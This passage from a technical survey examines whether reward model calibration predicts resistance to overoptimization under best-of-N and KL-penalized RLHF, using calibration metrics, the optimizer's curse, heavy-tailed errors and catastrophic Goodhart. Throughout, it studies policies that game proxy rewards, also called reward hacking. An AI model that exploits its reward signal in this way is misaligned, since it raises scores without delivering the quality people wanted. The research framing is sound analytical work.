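# Does reward model calibration predict resistance to overoptimization?

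## Reward models, calibration and overoptimization

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number rating how good the response is. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person or another AI system has picked the better of two responses, then use its scores in place of further human judgment. The language model they want to improve is called the policy. They either train it by reinforcement learning to write high-scoring responses, or have it write many responses and keep only the top-scoring one. When the comparisons come from people, the training procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

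A reward model's score is an imperfect proxy for quality. With enough optimization, the score keeps rising while quality levels off or gets worse, which researchers call overoptimization. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does badly on new examples of the task it trained on. An overoptimized policy does get better at raising the score, but the score no longer tracks what people wanted. Typical results are long, confident, unhelpful answers or repeated rare tokens that happen to score well.

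A forecaster is calibrated when events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Calibration also applies to reward models, because the gap between two scores implies a probability that one response is better. Practitioners hope that well-calibrated reward models are harder to exploit, because calibration can be measured before any policy training, with a labelled test set and some arithmetic. Finding overoptimization takes a finished policy and a trustworthy judge of its output. Even then, as Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, a bad result doesn't show whether the reward model or the policy training was at fault. The usual check that needs no policy training is rank accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the better response higher. Rank accuracy is an incomplete guide, since Wen and colleagues saw almost no loss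 of quality under optimization in one setting and a clear decline in another at similar accuracy.

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why calibration might predict resistance to overoptimization. It compared two reward models for coding agents that were about equally good at picking the best of several attempts, with gains of 4.7% and 4.5%. When the models were used as rewards for reinforcement learning, one supported steady improvement, while training with the other collapsed. The successful model was three times better calibrated. However, it was also better at telling successful attempts from failed ones in general, and the two models had trained on different mixtures of data, so the comparison cannot show that poor calibration caused the collapse.

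### Training on comparisons

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests between pairs. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the chance that A beats B at A's share of their combined strength. With each strength written as the exponential of a score r, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The difference r(A) − r(B) is called the margin. If A scores 3.1 and B scores 1.1, the margin is 2 and σ(2) is 0.88, so these scores imply 88% confidence that a judge would prefer A. Scores of 103.1 and 101.1 imply the same confidence, since the formula uses only the difference. Doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged but raises the margin in the first example to 4 and the confidence to 98%.

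Training minimizes the log loss, −log σ(margin), where the margin is the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. For the pair above, the loss is 0.13 if the judge chose A and 2.13 if the judge chose B. Because confident mistakes produce a large loss, minimizing it encourages calibration. If judges prefer A to B 70% of the time, the average loss is lowest at a margin of about 0.85, which corresponds to a confidence of 70%.

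That argument holds for an average over many judgments, but training on a finite dataset can produce different margins. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes how this happens in image and text classifiers. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the loss further only by becoming more confident, and it ends up overconfident on new examples. A reward model can become overconfident in the same way, by continuing to widen its margins. Developers commonly stop after a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting, and some use label smoothing, which replaces targets of 1 and 0 with softer ones such as 0.9 and 0.1.

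### Pairwise, score and tail calibration

Papers on reward models use the word "calibration" for at least three properties, and a model can have one without the others.

Pairwise calibration means that judges prefer response A in 70% of the pairs where the score margin implies a 70% chance that A is preferred. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss is meant to produce this property. *RewardUQ* (2026) measures it on a test set that contains every pair in both orders, so the result does not depend on which response came first. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to groups of four responses, where the scores imply a probability that each one is the best.

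Score calibration concerns single responses. Responses with a given score should have an average gold reward equal to that score. The gold reward is the measure that a study treats as the truth, such as human judgment or a passed test. For Shum and colleagues, the score runs from 0 to 1 and the gold reward is whether the code resolved the issue, so a calibrated score of 0.7 means that 70% of such attempts succeed. They give the example of a miscalibrated model that assigns 0.9 to attempts of which only 60% are correct. Reinforcement learning uses the score as the size of the reward, so this kind of error distorts every update to the policy.

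A small thought experiment separates these two properties. Take a reward model with perfect pairwise calibration and add 5 to the score of every response to a cooking question. No margin between two answers to the same question changes, so pairwise calibration survives. But a score of 6 now means one thing for a recipe and another for a proof. The reverse failure is just as easy to construct. Let two responses have perfectly calibrated scores of 0.9 and 0.1 for the chance of being correct. If their errors are independent and exactly one of the two is correct, it is the higher-scored one 98.8% of the time. The sigmoid of the raw margin, 0.8, gives only 69%. (Converting both scores to log-odds before subtracting gives the right figure.)

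Tail calibration concerns the highest-scoring responses, which optimization favors. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) rank the responses to a prompt by score and define Q(u) as the average gold reward of responses at rank u, where u runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Their summary statistic, tail excess, is the average of Q over the top ranks minus the average over all responses. A negative value means that the top-scoring responses are worse on average than a random draw. Because tail excess uses scores only to rank responses, it does not measure whether the scores themselves are correct, so tail calibration is closer to ranking quality near the top than to calibration in the forecaster's sense.

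The policy's confidence in its own answers is a separate subject from reward model calibration, though the two are described in similar terms. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) has "reward calibration" in its subtitle, but it examines the policy's overconfidence. The researchers asked language models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after each answer, and found that models were more overconfident after RLHF than before it. A policy can be overconfident about its answers whether or not its reward model was calibrated.

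### Measuring and correcting miscalibration

The standard summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Guo and colleagues sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. The table uses an invented test set of 1,000 pairs as an example. Confidence is the implied probability for the response that the reward model scores higher, so it cannot fall below 50%.

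| Confidence bin | Pairs | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–67% | 400 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| 67–83% | 300 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 83–100% | 300 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.68 | | **0.068** |

An ECE of 0.068 means that confidence differs from accuracy by about seven percentage points on average. Most of the error is in the most confident predictions, which the average doesn't show. ECE also depends on where the bin edges fall, and errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin.

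A more basic limitation is that a reward model can have an ECE of zero and still be unable to rank responses. If it gives every response the same score, every margin is 0 and every implied probability is 50%. On a test set that contains each pair in both orders, the first response wins exactly half the time, which matches the implied probability.

The Brier score does penalize such a model. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 or 0, and lower is better. (Some definitions sum over both outcomes, which doubles the number.) It belongs to the strictly proper scoring rules, whose expected value is lowest only when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. These rules also work without bins, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes. *Calibration in Context* (2026) splits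 the expected score into parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Discrimination is the credit for giving different forecasts to cases that turn out differently. Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always reports the base rate. If every pair in the table has its bin's average confidence and appears in the test set in both orders, miscalibration is 0.008, discrimination is 0.042 and uncertainty is 0.25, for a Brier score of 0.216. The constant reward model scores 0.25. Perfectly recalibrating the model in the table would lower its score by only 0.008, so most of the difference between a better and a worse reward model can lie in discrimination, which ECE does not measure.

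Temperature scaling is a simple recalibration method that divides every margin by one constant T, chosen to minimize the log loss on held-out data. A T above 1 shrinks all margins and so reduces confidence. Guo and colleagues used this method to cut the ECE of one image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3% without changing any predicted class. For the pairs in the table, the best T is about 1.9. It lowers the confidence of the top bin from 95% to 82%, close to the true 80%. The ECE falls only to 0.036, however, because the two lower bins remain underconfident, and a single constant cannot correct overconfidence in one bin and underconfidence in the others.

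Platt scaling multiplies the margin by a constant and adds an offset. *WildReward* (2026) fitted both numbers on half of a benchmark and measured an ECE of 2.76% on the other half. This ECE is for the corrected margins, so it isn't comparable with one computed on raw margins.

### Optimizing against the score

Best-of-N is the simplest way to optimize against a reward model. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change, and a larger N means more optimization.

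Reinforcement learning changes the weights. The usual objective is the average proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

average proxy reward − β × KL(optimized policy ‖ starting policy)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average, over responses written by the optimized policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under that policy and its probability under the starting policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical. Researchers use it to measure how much optimization has taken place and call it the KL distance, although, as Lambert notes, it is not a true distance in the mathematical sense. The coefficient β sets how strongly the optimized policy is penalized for diverging from the starting policy.

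For best-of-N, KL distance can be estimated with the formula log N − (N−1)/N. It gives 0.6 for N = 4, 3.2 for N = 64 and 5.9 for N = 1,000, so each further unit of KL distance requires close to three times as many samples. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, though papers had treated it as exact for years. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) contains the same bound. The counterexample from Beirami and colleagues is a policy with two equally likely responses, for which the true KL distance can never exceed log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to exact when every response is so improbable that the same one rarely appears twice among the N samples. Long free-form text usually meets that condition,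 but a prompt with a handful of likely answers may not.

Recalibration affects best-of-N and KL-penalized optimization differently. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so temperature scaling can halve a reward model's ECE without changing any selected response. Under the KL-penalized objective, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β), up to normalization, so dividing all the scores by T has the same effect as multiplying β by T. Correcting an overconfident reward model with temperature scaling is therefore equivalent to raising the KL penalty, which a developer could do without measuring calibration.

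The arithmetic of best-of-N also explains the interest in the tail. Gui and colleagues write the expected gold reward of the selected response as

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) × N u^(N−1) du, with u from 0 to 1.

The weight N u^(N−1) concentrates near u = 1 as N grows. At N = 64, about half of it lies above the 99th percentile of scores. Suppose a reward model is perfectly score-calibrated except in the top 1% of responses, where it overstates the gold reward by 0.5. This error adds only 0.005 to its ECE, computed on scores, but the responses selected by best-of-64 will be overrated by 0.24 on average.

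### The gold and proxy set-up

Detecting overoptimization requires a gold reward to compare with the proxy reward. Human judgment is the natural choice, but it is expensive because the effects are often small and a curve needs many measurements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard, an approach most later experiments have copied. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. This produced smooth curves relating gold reward to KL distance.

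This design makes the true score easy to obtain but is less realistic. The gold and proxy models share an architecture, so comparing their scores cannot reveal a weakness they have in common. The labels were also cleaner than human ones, because the response that the gold model scored higher was always labelled as preferred, however small the difference. Gao and colleagues noted that such all-or-nothing labels are themselves miscalibrated, and they rescaled the proxy scores afterwards to compensate. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. In mathematics and programming, researchers can do without a gold model and check answers against a known solution or a suite of tests.

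### Two meanings of resistance

Resistance to overoptimization can mean that the gap between the predicted (proxy) reward and the actual (gold) reward stays small, so that if the proxy reward rises by 2, the gold reward rises by nearly 2. It can also mean that the gold reward peaks late, or never falls, as optimization continues. Developers need a small gap to forecast a policy's quality, but the position of the peak matters more when they are deciding how far to optimize.

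In a simple model from Gao and colleagues, the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. A response with a proxy score 4 above the average then has, on average, a gold reward 2 above it. The expected gold gain is always half the predicted gain, so the shortfall grows without limit as scores rise, but the gold reward never turns down. Halving every score's distance from the average calibrates the scores and closes the gap between predicted and actual reward. Best-of-N still selects exactly the same responses, so recalibration provides resistance in the sense of a small gap but doesn't change the gold curve.

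Further optimization can also do harm when the gap between proxy and gold reward is small. For example, a conservative proxy might rise by 0.01 while the gold reward falls by 0.03. In practice, the gap can also widen without a measurable change in gold reward. Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy reward at a given KL distance but did not measurably change the gold reward.

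Neither meaning covers policy regret, which developers also care about. Policy regret is the gold reward lost by optimizing the proxy instead of the gold reward itself. Wen and colleagues tried to predict it and found that ECE barely correlates with it. A reward model that gives every response the same score shows why regret needs separate attention. Its pairwise ECE is zero, it correctly predicts no gain, and its gold curve never falls, but a policy optimized against it misses all the improvement that optimizing the gold reward would have brought.

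## What theory says calibration can guarantee under optimization

The option with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than its estimate, even when the estimates have no systematic bias, because overestimated options are more likely to rank first. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this effect in decision analysis, where a company might estimate the worth of several projects and fund the one that looks best. Suppose three projects are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the company overestimates the project it funds by that amount on average.

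Real differences between the options reduce the expected disappointment, because the best option is then chosen more often. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes a simulation error in the original paper and shows that disappointment falls more slowly as these differences grow than first reported. When the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the best one is chosen 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is still 0.54, not the 0.22 originally reported.

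Best-of-N is the same kind of choice, usually with far more options. The largest of 64 independent errors averages 2.34 standard deviations.

Smith and Winkler propose replacing each estimate with a posterior mean, the expected true value given the evidence. For a reward model, the corresponding condition is that each score equals the expected gold reward of its response, given all the scores in the comparison. The winner's expected gold reward then equals its score for any N, because the scores alone determine the winner and the expectation is already conditioned on all of them.

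An unbiased score is right on average over repeated noisy scorings of one response, but selection picks responses by their scores, so the selected response's score can still be too high on average. Calibration prevents this because a calibrated score is right on average over all the responses that receive it.

Even ordinary score calibration can fall short of the condition, because calibration tests usually pool responses to many prompts. Suppose all responses to a given prompt are equally good, but quality varies between prompts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each raw score is this quality plus independent noise, also with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the reward model outputs half the raw score. The scores are perfectly calibrated on a test set of mixed prompts, so responses that score 1 have an average gold reward of 1. But best-of-64 on a single prompt selects on noise alone,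 so across prompts the winner's score averages 1.17 while its gold reward averages 0.

Calculating posterior means correctly also requires knowing how noisy the scores are. If a developer halves every score but the noise variance on some hard prompts is 3 instead of 1, the scores on those prompts should have been quartered, and the winner's halved score will be twice its expected gold reward. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, address a similar weakness in online experiments with a method that adjusts how far it pulls each experiment's estimate toward the average, so that the result depends less on the analyst's assumed prior.

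### The Gaussian case

The simple model from Gao and colleagues, with gold reward and noise both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, shows how much this guarantee is worth. By symmetry, each accounts on average for half of any given score, so a response that scores s has an expected gold reward of s/2. With other variances, Gao and colleagues show that the factor is

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

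The scores have a variance of 2, so the highest of 64 scores is √2 × 2.34, or 3.31, on average. The table compares the raw scores with halved scores, which are true posterior means.

| Average at N = 64 | Raw scores | Halved scores |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's score | 3.31 | 1.66 |
| Winner's gold reward | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| Highest gold reward among the 64 | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| Winner's score minus its gold reward | 1.66 | 0 |
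| Regret | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Halving the scores makes the prediction exact, but the same response wins and the developer still loses 0.69 compared with choosing by gold reward.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, derive an identity for experiments that explains why the two problems come apart. In the terms used here, it reads

(winner's score − winner's gold reward) − (winner's score − highest gold reward) = regret.

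The winner's score cancels, which leaves a quantity that depends only on which response wins. The two brackets are 1.66 and 0.97 with raw scores and 0 and −0.69 with halved scores, so the difference is 0.69 in both cases. In simulations of experiments with two treatments, Berman and colleagues found that uncorrected estimates were the best basis for choosing a treatment whenever the two really differed. When the difference was small or moderate, a correction called cross-fitting gave a less biased estimate of how the winner would perform, but it did not improve the choice of treatment.

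Lowering regret requires better information about the responses. In the Gaussian model, the winner's expected gold reward is 2.34 times the correlation between score and gold reward. Cutting the noise variance from 1 to 0.25 raises that correlation from 0.71 to 0.89, raises rank accuracy from 75% to 85%, and lowers regret from 0.69 to 0.25. Both reward models have zero calibration error once correctly rescaled, so a developer could not tell them apart by calibration error alone.

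### What rescaling can and cannot change

The Gaussian result extends to every strictly increasing transformation of the scores, because best-of-N depends only on their order. Platt scaling with a positive multiplier therefore leaves every choice unchanged, just as temperature scaling does. Gao and colleagues also expected their rescaling of the proxy scores to matter little in their reinforcement learning runs, because most of those runs had no KL penalty and the Adam optimizer is insensitive to the scale of the loss.

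Reward models that rank responses identically can have almost any ECE and still produce the same best-of-N curve. If ECE correlates with outcomes across a collection of reward models, it must be because ECE varies with something else, such as ranking quality.

One kind of recalibration, full score calibration, does affect best-of-N. It replaces each score with the average gold reward of the responses that receive it, which can improve selection where higher-scoring responses are worse on average. Suppose responses scoring 8 have an average gold reward of 0.7 and those scoring 10 an average of 0.4. The corrected scores rank the first group higher, so best-of-N makes different and better choices. Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it preserves the order of the scores. Isotonic regression, also a common recalibration method, fits a curve that never decreases, so it could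 at most tie the two groups.

Under a KL penalty, temperature scaling does change the outcome, since it acts like a change in the penalty coefficient β. In the Gaussian model with β = 0.5, optimizing the raw scores gives an average gold reward of 2 at a KL distance of 4, while optimizing the halved scores gives 1 at a KL distance of 1. If each unit of KL distance really reduces a policy's value by 0.5, the first policy has a net value of 2 − 2 = 0, the same as the starting policy, and the second has a net value of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Calibration gives the developer the trade-off between gold reward and KL distance that β was meant to set. But a developer who cares only about gold reward, and treats the penalty as a precaution, would do better here with the raw, overconfident scores.

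Gao and colleagues likened the effect of the KL penalty in their experiments to that of stopping training early. To the extent that this holds elsewhere, temperature scaling before training should also have an effect like stopping early.

A nonlinear transformation of the reward can change the optimized policy in ways that no choice of β can. For example, if three responses are equally likely under the starting policy and score 0, 1 and 2, the optimized policy with β = 1 produces them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. Lowering the top score to 1.2 keeps the ranking but changes the shares to 14%, 39% and 47%. With the original, evenly spaced scores, the ratio of the second response's probability to the first's equals the ratio of the third's to the second's for every β. The compressed scores break this equality, so no β could produce these shares from the original scores. If the reward model overestimates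 the quality of its top-scoring responses, relying less on them is an improvement, and it comes from correcting the shape of the calibration curve.

### Why more samples can lower quality

Whether best-of-N ever gets worse as N grows depends on Q(u), the average gold reward at score rank u. In the formula for V(N), the winner's expected gold reward, Q(u) has the weight N u^(N−1) because a response at rank u wins if all N − 1 others rank below it, which has probability u^(N−1), and any of the N responses can be the winner. Gui and colleagues also derive the gain from one more sample:

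V(N+1) − V(N) = ∫ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u).

An extra sample changes the result only if it beats the current winner. For each rank u, the factor u^N (1 − u) is the probability that the current winner ranks below u and the new response ranks above u. Since this factor is never negative, another sample can lower the expected gold reward only if Q falls somewhere. Even if Q does fall, the expected gold reward may not, because gains at other ranks can outweigh the fall.

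The factor is largest at u = N/(N+1), which is the 80th percentile for N = 4 and about the 98.5th for N = 64. A reward model that is unreliable only among its top 1% of scores may therefore look excellent at small N and do serious damage at larger N.

| N | Share of winners from the top 1% of scores |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 64 | 47% |
| 256 | 92% |

In an extreme case, 99% of a policy's responses have a gold reward of 0.9, and the reward model scores them correctly. The other 1% have a gold reward of 0, but the reward model gives them a perfect 1. With rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, the average calibration error is 0.01, the most that errors on 1% of responses can produce. The policy's average gold reward is 0.89 before optimization, but it falls to 0.47 with best-of-64 sampling and 0.07 with best-of-256.

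A small enough calibration error still limits the average error in the winner's score. The weight N u^(N−1) never exceeds N, so if scores differ from expected gold reward by ε on average over the responses to a prompt, the winner's score is off by at most Nε on average. Keeping that bound below 0.05 at N = 64 requires ε below about 0.0008. A test set of a few thousand labelled responses is too small to show that ε is that low, especially for each prompt separately.

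Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) developed the rank-based framework behind this analysis in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Their claim that the best-of-N curve turns at most once for any bounded gold reward is too strong. Let Q be 0 up to the median, 1 from there to the 99th percentile, 0 from there to the 99.99th, and 1 above that. The expected gold reward is 0.49 at N = 1, 0.90 at N = 10, 0.10 at N = 1,000 and almost 1 at N = 100,000. The curve turns twice, so stopping at the first decline does not guarantee that a developer has found the best N.

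Gui and colleagues prove that the best-of-N curve has no more turning points than Q. If Q has a single peak, so does the curve, and it is safe to stop increasing N at the first decline. But the average Q over many prompts can have several peaks even if each prompt's Q has only one, for instance when easy prompts peak early and hard ones late.

No measurement up to a given N can rule out a decline at larger N. A defect in the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until N approaches 1/δ, so a developer who has sampled 256 responses per prompt has learned almost nothing about the top 0.01% of scores.

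### How the type of error shapes the tail

A response can get an extremely high score because it is very good or because the scoring error is very large. Which explanation is more plausible depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. The table gives the chance that a response is correct for four types of error, in an example where half of all responses are correct. Each score is the error plus 1 for a correct response or 0 for an incorrect one.

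| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student-t errors | Normal errors, wider for incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% | 65% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% | 69% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% | 60% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% | 12% |
| 10 | >99.9% | 73% | 60% | <0.1% |

(The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1, except that incorrect responses in the last column have 1.5. The Laplace distribution has scale 1 and the Student-t distribution 3 degrees of freedom.)

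When errors are normally distributed, each additional unit of error is less likely than the one before, so the higher a response's score, the more likely the response is to be correct. Gui and colleagues prove that if these errors are independent of the gold reward and the gold reward is bounded, best-of-N approaches the highest possible gold reward as N grows. Progress is slow at large N because the top score grows only with the square root of log N.

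Under a Laplace distribution, whose density falls by the same factor with each unit from the center, a score of 10 is no better evidence than a score of 1. The best-of-N curve rises and then levels off above the average.

Student-t errors are heavy-tailed, which means very large errors are rare, but far less rare than under a normal distribution. An error of 10 is almost as plausible as an error of 9, so a very high score is weak evidence of quality, and the winner's expected gold reward falls back to that of a random response as N grows. With 3 degrees of freedom and half the responses correct, Gui and colleagues calculate that quality peaks at N = 11. Mixing even a tiny proportion of heavy-tailed errors into otherwise normal ones leads to the same result, although it may take a very large N.

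Optimization does the most harm in the last column, where the errors are normally distributed but vary more for incorrect responses. A response that scores far enough above the rest is then almost certainly incorrect. In general, when errors are normal, the gold reward of the best-of-N response approaches the level at which the errors vary most as N grows. If that level is below average, enough samples will make the policy worse than choosing at random.

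A reward model can be perfectly calibrated in any of the four cases if it outputs the percentages in the table instead of the raw scores. With normal errors, this would not change which responses are selected. With Laplace errors, all responses with raw scores above 1 would tie. In the last two cases, calibrated scores would favor responses with raw scores around 2 over those at 10, which would prevent the decline. This recalibration needs labelled examples from the far tail, where they are scarcest.

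Gui and colleagues tested the theory in simulations with gold rewards spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, which gives them a standard deviation of 1. They combined nine types of error with six levels of correlation between score and gold reward, from 0.5 to 0.95, and drew 20,000 sets of 512 candidates for each combination. Normal and Laplace errors never produced a decline in gold reward. Student-t errors with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom produced one at every correlation. With 30 degrees of freedom, they produced none up to N = 512, although the theory predicts one at larger N.

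A higher correlation delayed and reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and reduced the subsequent loss from 0.50 to 0.30. So a better reward model of the same type lets a developer use a larger N before the decline begins, here a little under three times as large.

In a separate set of simulations, the errors varied most for the worst responses. Gold reward peaked between N = 4 and N = 32 and then declined at four of the six correlations. At the lowest correlation, it fell by 1.94 from its peak. Since no response is worth more than 1.73, best-of-512 ended up worse than random selection. One of the failing reward models had a rank accuracy of 83%, which would look respectable on a benchmark. When the errors instead varied most for the best responses, gold reward was highest at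 N = 512 in all six cases.

These results depend on the range of gold rewards. When Gui and colleagues replaced the bounded rewards with normally distributed ones, which have no upper limit, only 17 of 54 combinations declined, compared with 24 before. Without an upper limit, a very high score can come from a very good response even when the errors have fairly heavy tails. The simulations confirm the mathematics under known error distributions, but a developer can't use them to determine which distribution a given reward model has. Gui and colleagues also found that failures in the tail were rare in real reward models.

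### Heavy tails under a KL penalty

Best-of-N can return only responses sampled from the starting policy. Reinforcement learning can make a rare response common, and the KL penalty is supposed to discourage this. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove that the penalty may not be enough, because if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL distance from the starting policy.

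The construction raises the probability of extremely high-scoring responses by a small amount. Suppose the proxy reward exceeds t with probability t^(−3), for t ≥ 1. One response in a billion then scores above 1,000. A policy that raises this share to 1% increases the average proxy reward by about 15, at a KL distance of 0.15. Raising the share of responses that score above 100,000 to 0.01% gives the same increase at a KL distance of 0.0024. If the proxy reward had a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, an increase of 15 would require a KL distance of at least 150.

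The second policy behaves like the starting policy 99.99% of the time, so its gold reward is almost unchanged unless the rare responses are extraordinarily good. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. They note that the theorem shows only that such policies exist. Whether training finds one depends on the training process, and they think KL distance and proxy reward are more likely to rise together.

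Current reward models may not have the necessary heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best sequence in 1% of responses would have raised average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL distance of about 13. These results are only indirect evidence about errors, because they describe the distribution of scores. The search could also cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses.

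Score calibration helps in one respect, by preventing heavy-tailed scores when the gold reward is bounded. If the gold reward lies between 0 and 1, calibrated scores must too. Forcing scores into a fixed range is riskier when the gold reward has no natural limit. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that would no longer have an incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

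Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of gold reward, and gold reward has no upper limit, then gold reward increases without limit as the KL penalty is relaxed. Yet Gao and colleagues had seen gold reward fall in practice. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors are not independent of gold reward in practice, because the features that earn an undeserved high score also tend to make a response worse.

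Kwa and colleagues illustrate the danger with a proxy that is unbiased at every level of gold reward. Gold rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Responses with a gold reward between −1 and 1 receive noisy scores, and all others receive exactly correct ones. Responses with extreme scores then come almost entirely from the noisy middle group, since an error of 10 there is far more likely than a true reward of 10. Kwa and colleagues say the average gold reward approaches 0 as the score rises, but it actually approaches 1, because a response at the top of the middle group needs a slightly smaller error to reach the same score. Either way, the average gold reward stays bounded while the proxy reward grows without limit, so the proxy is badly miscalibrated at high scores despite being unbiased at every gold reward.

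### When the policy leaves the calibrated distribution

A calibration result measured on the starting policy's responses still holds after optimization if optimization changes only how often each score occurs, not the mix of responses that receive a given score. For a single prompt, best-of-N and the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective both meet this condition. A reward model that is score-calibrated on each prompt under the starting policy would therefore correctly predict the average gold reward of either one.

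Trained policies do not follow the exact solution. Suppose that half of the responses scoring 0.8 are careful answers with a gold reward of 1 and half are padded answers with a gold reward of 0.6. Their average gold reward is 0.8, so the score is calibrated. If padding is easier to learn and training raises the padded share of these responses to 90%, their average gold reward falls to 0.64. The reward model is then no longer calibrated, even though it gives each response the same score as before.

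Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how much a reward model's error can grow as the policy changes. They measure this error by its mean square on responses from the starting policy, which is stricter than calibration because errors that cancel still count. A coefficient C measures the change in policy. It is the ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the starting policy, averaged over responses from the new policy. C is 1 if the policy doesn't change. The average error under the new policy is at most √C times the root-mean-square error under the starting policy.

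For best-of-64, C is about 32, so a root-mean-square error of 0.05 can become an average error of at most 0.28. A policy that shifts some normally distributed feature of its responses by three standard deviations has a KL distance of 4.5, not much above the 3.2 of best-of-64, but its C is about 8,100. The same root-mean-square error then gives a bound of 4.5 on the average error, which guarantees nothing because rewards between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1.

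In practice, low average error can coexist with high regret only if the errors fall in the wrong places, but Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can rule this out. For any method that uses an imperfect reward model to choose responses from the starting policy, there are cases in which regret is at least a quarter of √C times the root-mean-square error, where C is calculated for the better policy that the method is trying to match. If good responses are rare under the starting policy, even a quite accurate reward model may not find them reliably.

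Best-of-N does worse than this limit. Its regret has an upper bound with two main parts, given here without constants and logarithms:

C/N + √N × (root-mean-square error).

As the number of samples increases, the first part shrinks because the samples are more likely to include a good response, and the second grows because they are also more likely to include a badly overrated one. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which regret does grow in proportion to √N, even though a good policy is close to the starting one.

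The paper proposes a different selection rule, inference-time pessimism, that avoids this growth. The rule gives no weight to responses below a threshold score and weights the rest in proportion to how far they exceed it, so no single score can dominate as it does in best-of-N. Its guarantee matches the theoretical limit up to a constant factor and doesn't weaken as N increases. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy rose and then fell as N increased under best-of-N, but the gains lasted under the new rule.

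Huang and colleagues also note that the KL-penalized policy can lack this guarantee whatever the value of β. The policy weights each response by an exponential of its score, so one overrated response can receive enormous weight. Temperature scaling is equivalent to changing β, so it cannot provide the guarantee either.

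## How well calibrated reward models are, and on which responses

Reward model calibration is measured on a particular set of responses. Most published figures come from fixed benchmarks, whose responses nobody has optimized against the reward model being tested. The oldest evidence is an exception, because the same researchers measured calibration and then trained policies on the reward model's scores.

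### Preference models for an early assistant

In 2022 Anthropic trained a series of reward models, which it called preference models, to build a chat assistant with RLHF. Crowdworkers talked with language models and at each turn picked the more helpful of two responses or, in conversations meant to provoke bad behavior, the more harmful one. The preference models had between 13 million and 52 billion parameters and were typically trained for a single pass through the data.

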